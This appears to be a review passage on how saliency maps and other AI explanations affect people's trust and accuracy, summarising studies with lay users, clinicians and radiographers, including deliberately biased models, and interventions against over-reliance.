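Predicting a network's answers tests understanding, but users more often have to decide whether to accept an answer. Kim and colleagues studied that decision with nearly 1,000 participants in *HIVE* (2021). They compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be easier to explain: ProtoPNet, the network that compares birds' heads and throats with stored examples; ProtoTree, which arranges similar comparisons in a decision tree; and BagNet, which classifies a picture from small patches.

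Explanations made participants trust the networks' predictions, even when these were wrong. The explanations for right and wrong predictions were also too similar for people to tell which predictions were right. The readable networks that some critics prefer to heat maps therefore had a similar problem.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that this comparison was unfair to networks such as ProtoPNet. Participants didn't see the numbers for how strongly a picture matched each prototype, which the network uses to reach its answer. They also had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people do inconsistently. The paper proposes a rival test, which is a motive to find fault with this one. The objection about the missing numbers is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the result for Grad-CAM, which doesn't use prototypes.

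In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users and 11 experts to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Saliency maps were no more effective than a simpler aid, similar pictures from the training data. On the harder task of recognising dog breeds, people using the network with saliency maps did worse than the network alone.

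A similar training picture may help because people can compare it directly with the new photograph. If a network labels a dog "Siberian husky" and the most similar training pictures show dogs with different ears, the user has a reason to doubt the label. With a map that highlights the ears, the user has to remember what a husky's ears look like. Nguyen and colleagues also found that maps with good scores on automatic tests didn't reliably help people more, so a developer can't choose a map for users by its test score alone.

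### A shortcut nobody suspects

An engineer might use maps to find faults in a network instead of judging individual answers. Many participants in the husky experiment, which is often cited as evidence that this works, had suspected the snow before they saw an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial signals to training pictures so that the networks demonstrably relied on those signals, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what the signal was.

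"Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" tested whether explanations, including saliency maps, help users detect a network's reliance on spurious signals in its training data. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know the signal, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some saliency maps also suggested that a network relied on a spurious signal when it didn't.

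Finding an unsuspected shortcut is much harder than confirming a suspected one. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's metal token can compare the maps for X-rays with and without it. If she doesn't know what to test, she has to look through ordinary maps for something odd, and there may be nothing odd to see. When an animal classifier relies on blurred backgrounds, for example, the map may highlight the edge of the animal, where sharp and blurred areas meet, and look exactly as she would expect.

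This search takes even longer if the maps also highlight features that the network doesn't use, because the engineer has to investigate each one before she can dismiss it. Researchers who planted the shortcut don't have this problem, because they already know which highlighted feature it is.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A doctor who sees a saliency map highlight something irrelevant ought to distrust the model's diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians do so in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. *The Hospitalist* reports that each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart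 failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

In a study described in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 clinicians assessed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73 per cent. For six other patients, they saw a model's predictions, and 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density.

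| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models caused about 11 extra wrong assessments in every 100, mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have. Heat maps prevented only about two of these, which wasn't statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had chosen explanations they considered obvious, which highlighted only irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and had expected clinicians to notice and ignore the predictions.

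This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, because the maps gave clinicians the information they needed, but clinicians still had to realise that highlighted bone has little to do with pneumonia and reject the prediction. The study is limited because it was an online survey, so a wrong answer harmed nobody, and because the participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better.

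In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). Some advice came with a "local" explanation, which directed the physician to an area of the X-ray, and some with a "global" explanation, which gave more general reasoning and used similar images from earlier examinations.

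Physicians were more accurate with local explanations than with global ones when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, local explanations gave no such advantage. Physicians also tended to accept advice with local explanations more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation affected physicians' performance and trust even when they weren't aware of it. If so, asking physicians whether an explanation influenced them won't reveal how much it did.

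### When a heat map makes accuracy worse

In another study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) measured both the decisions and the trust of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant decided whether three sets of arm and hand X-rays showed an abnormality, first unaided, then with a Grad-CAM map, and finally with the network's diagnosis and its confidence. The network had done well on its original test data but was right about only 12 of the 21 sets in this study, which made the study a good test of over-reliance.

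| X-rays | Unaided accuracy | After the heat map | After the network's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Network wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Even when the network was right, the heat map didn't help. On X-rays with an abnormality, it significantly reduced accuracy, from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent. This fall is larger than the one in the table because the statistical test gave students and qualified radiographers equal weight. Students reported changing their minds after 23.5 per cent of heat maps, compared with 14.3 per cent for qualified radiographers.

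The higher scores after the network's diagnosis are harder to interpret. By then, participants had already seen the heat maps, and they gave one answer per set of X-rays instead of one per picture. A fracture visible from only one angle could count as several errors under the earlier scoring but one under the later. Unaided accuracy was also low, possibly because 43 per cent of participants did the survey on mobile phones. The comparison before and after the heat map is more reliable because participants judged the same pictures in the same way.

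### Why maps fail to warn people

This may be partly because people treat any explanation as a sign of competence. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan, who asked people to identify deceptive reviews with help from a model. Highlighting words in the reviews increased people's trust in the model's predictions, even when the researchers chose the words at random. A heat map may have the same effect, because it makes the network seem to have examined the picture carefully.

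Checking an explanation also takes effort. Naiseh and colleagues found that physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complicated or likely to delay a decision. Some used explanations only to confirm what they already thought.

Skipping an explanation can be a reasonable choice for a busy person. Suppose a network is wrong about one patient in ten, and a thorough check takes three minutes and catches any error. A doctor who checks every patient spends 30 minutes for each error she finds. If an explanation cut the check to 30 seconds, she would spend only five minutes per error. A heat map probably doesn't save that much time, because she still has to examine the highlighted patch and decide whether it is diseased.

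Even a doctor who tries to interpret a saliency map has to work out the reason for the model's decision herself, because the map shows only where the network responded. In Jabbour's study, the heat map highlighted a bone, and a clinician had to connect the bone to the patient's age and then infer the model's mistaken rule about age and pneumonia.

### Studies that found a benefit

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review covering many kinds of explanation, lists 13 studies of how explanations affect performance in medical decisions. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

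At least two studies with favourable results showed participants only correct advice. In one, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice that sometimes included marks showing where the condition was. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the marks made internal and emergency medicine physicians more accurate but had no significant effect for radiologists. In the other, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could impair participants' performance.

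If all the advice is correct, anything that makes people accept it more often will improve their accuracy, even if it would also make them accept wrong advice. Testing only with correct advice is like testing an explanation on only the 90 cases that the model got right in the earlier example of 100. These studies therefore show that marks can help non-specialist physicians find an abnormality, but not whether the marks produce appropriate trust.

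The 2026 systematic review describes a better test of what a map adds to a prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when the map was added. The last increase, one extra correct answer in every 125 readings, wasn't statistically significant.

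There is also some evidence that explanations can make people suspicious of an AI when it is wrong. Two studies in the review of performance found that clinicians trusted or understood the AI less after it explained incorrect advice. Explanations should lower trust in bad advice, but this is a success only if clinicians then make fewer mistakes.

### Ways to reduce over-reliance

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an experiment with 199 people, along with making people wait for the answer or ask for it. Participants in these groups relied less on wrong answers than those who were just given an answer and an explanation.

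The radiography studies suggest that deciding before seeing a heat map doesn't ensure that people use it well. All 94 participants in the 2025 study gave their own answer first, and the map still made them less accurate on abnormal X-rays. The 12 reporting radiographers in the earlier study also decided first and hardly ever changed their minds. Sticking to her first answer protects a radiographer when the network is wrong, but it also keeps her from correcting her own mistakes when the network is right.

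*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people used a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. How much they over-relied on the AI depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money they could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them was easier than solving the maze.

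A diagnosis is rarely as easy to check as a line drawn through a maze, where anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, but some explanations make checking easier than a heat map does. One of Wagner and Schlippe's sample reports accompanies a diagnosis of atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, yet it describes only a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A doctor can notice that contradiction without knowing anything about the network. A heat map of the same X-ray could highlight the pneumothorax without showing that the label was wrong.

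The form of a written explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave physicians advice from language models. Physicians made the best diagnoses and relied on the advice more appropriately when it included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though physicians are used to such lists.

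Showing the model's confidence may also help people decide which answers to check, and Khan and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that it can bring people's trust closer to the model's actual reliability. It would help less when the model has high confidence in a wrong answer. In the 2025 radiography study, the network gave one incorrect diagnosis with 99.3 per cent confidence.

Naiseh and colleagues proposed adding friction, for example by requiring clinicians to confirm a decision before it takes effect. They developed the idea in design sessions with eight participants, so it still needs a proper trial. A hospital would also have to persuade its staff to accept the delay. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. If a hospital lets its doctors choose the explanation they like best, they may therefore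 catch fewer errors.
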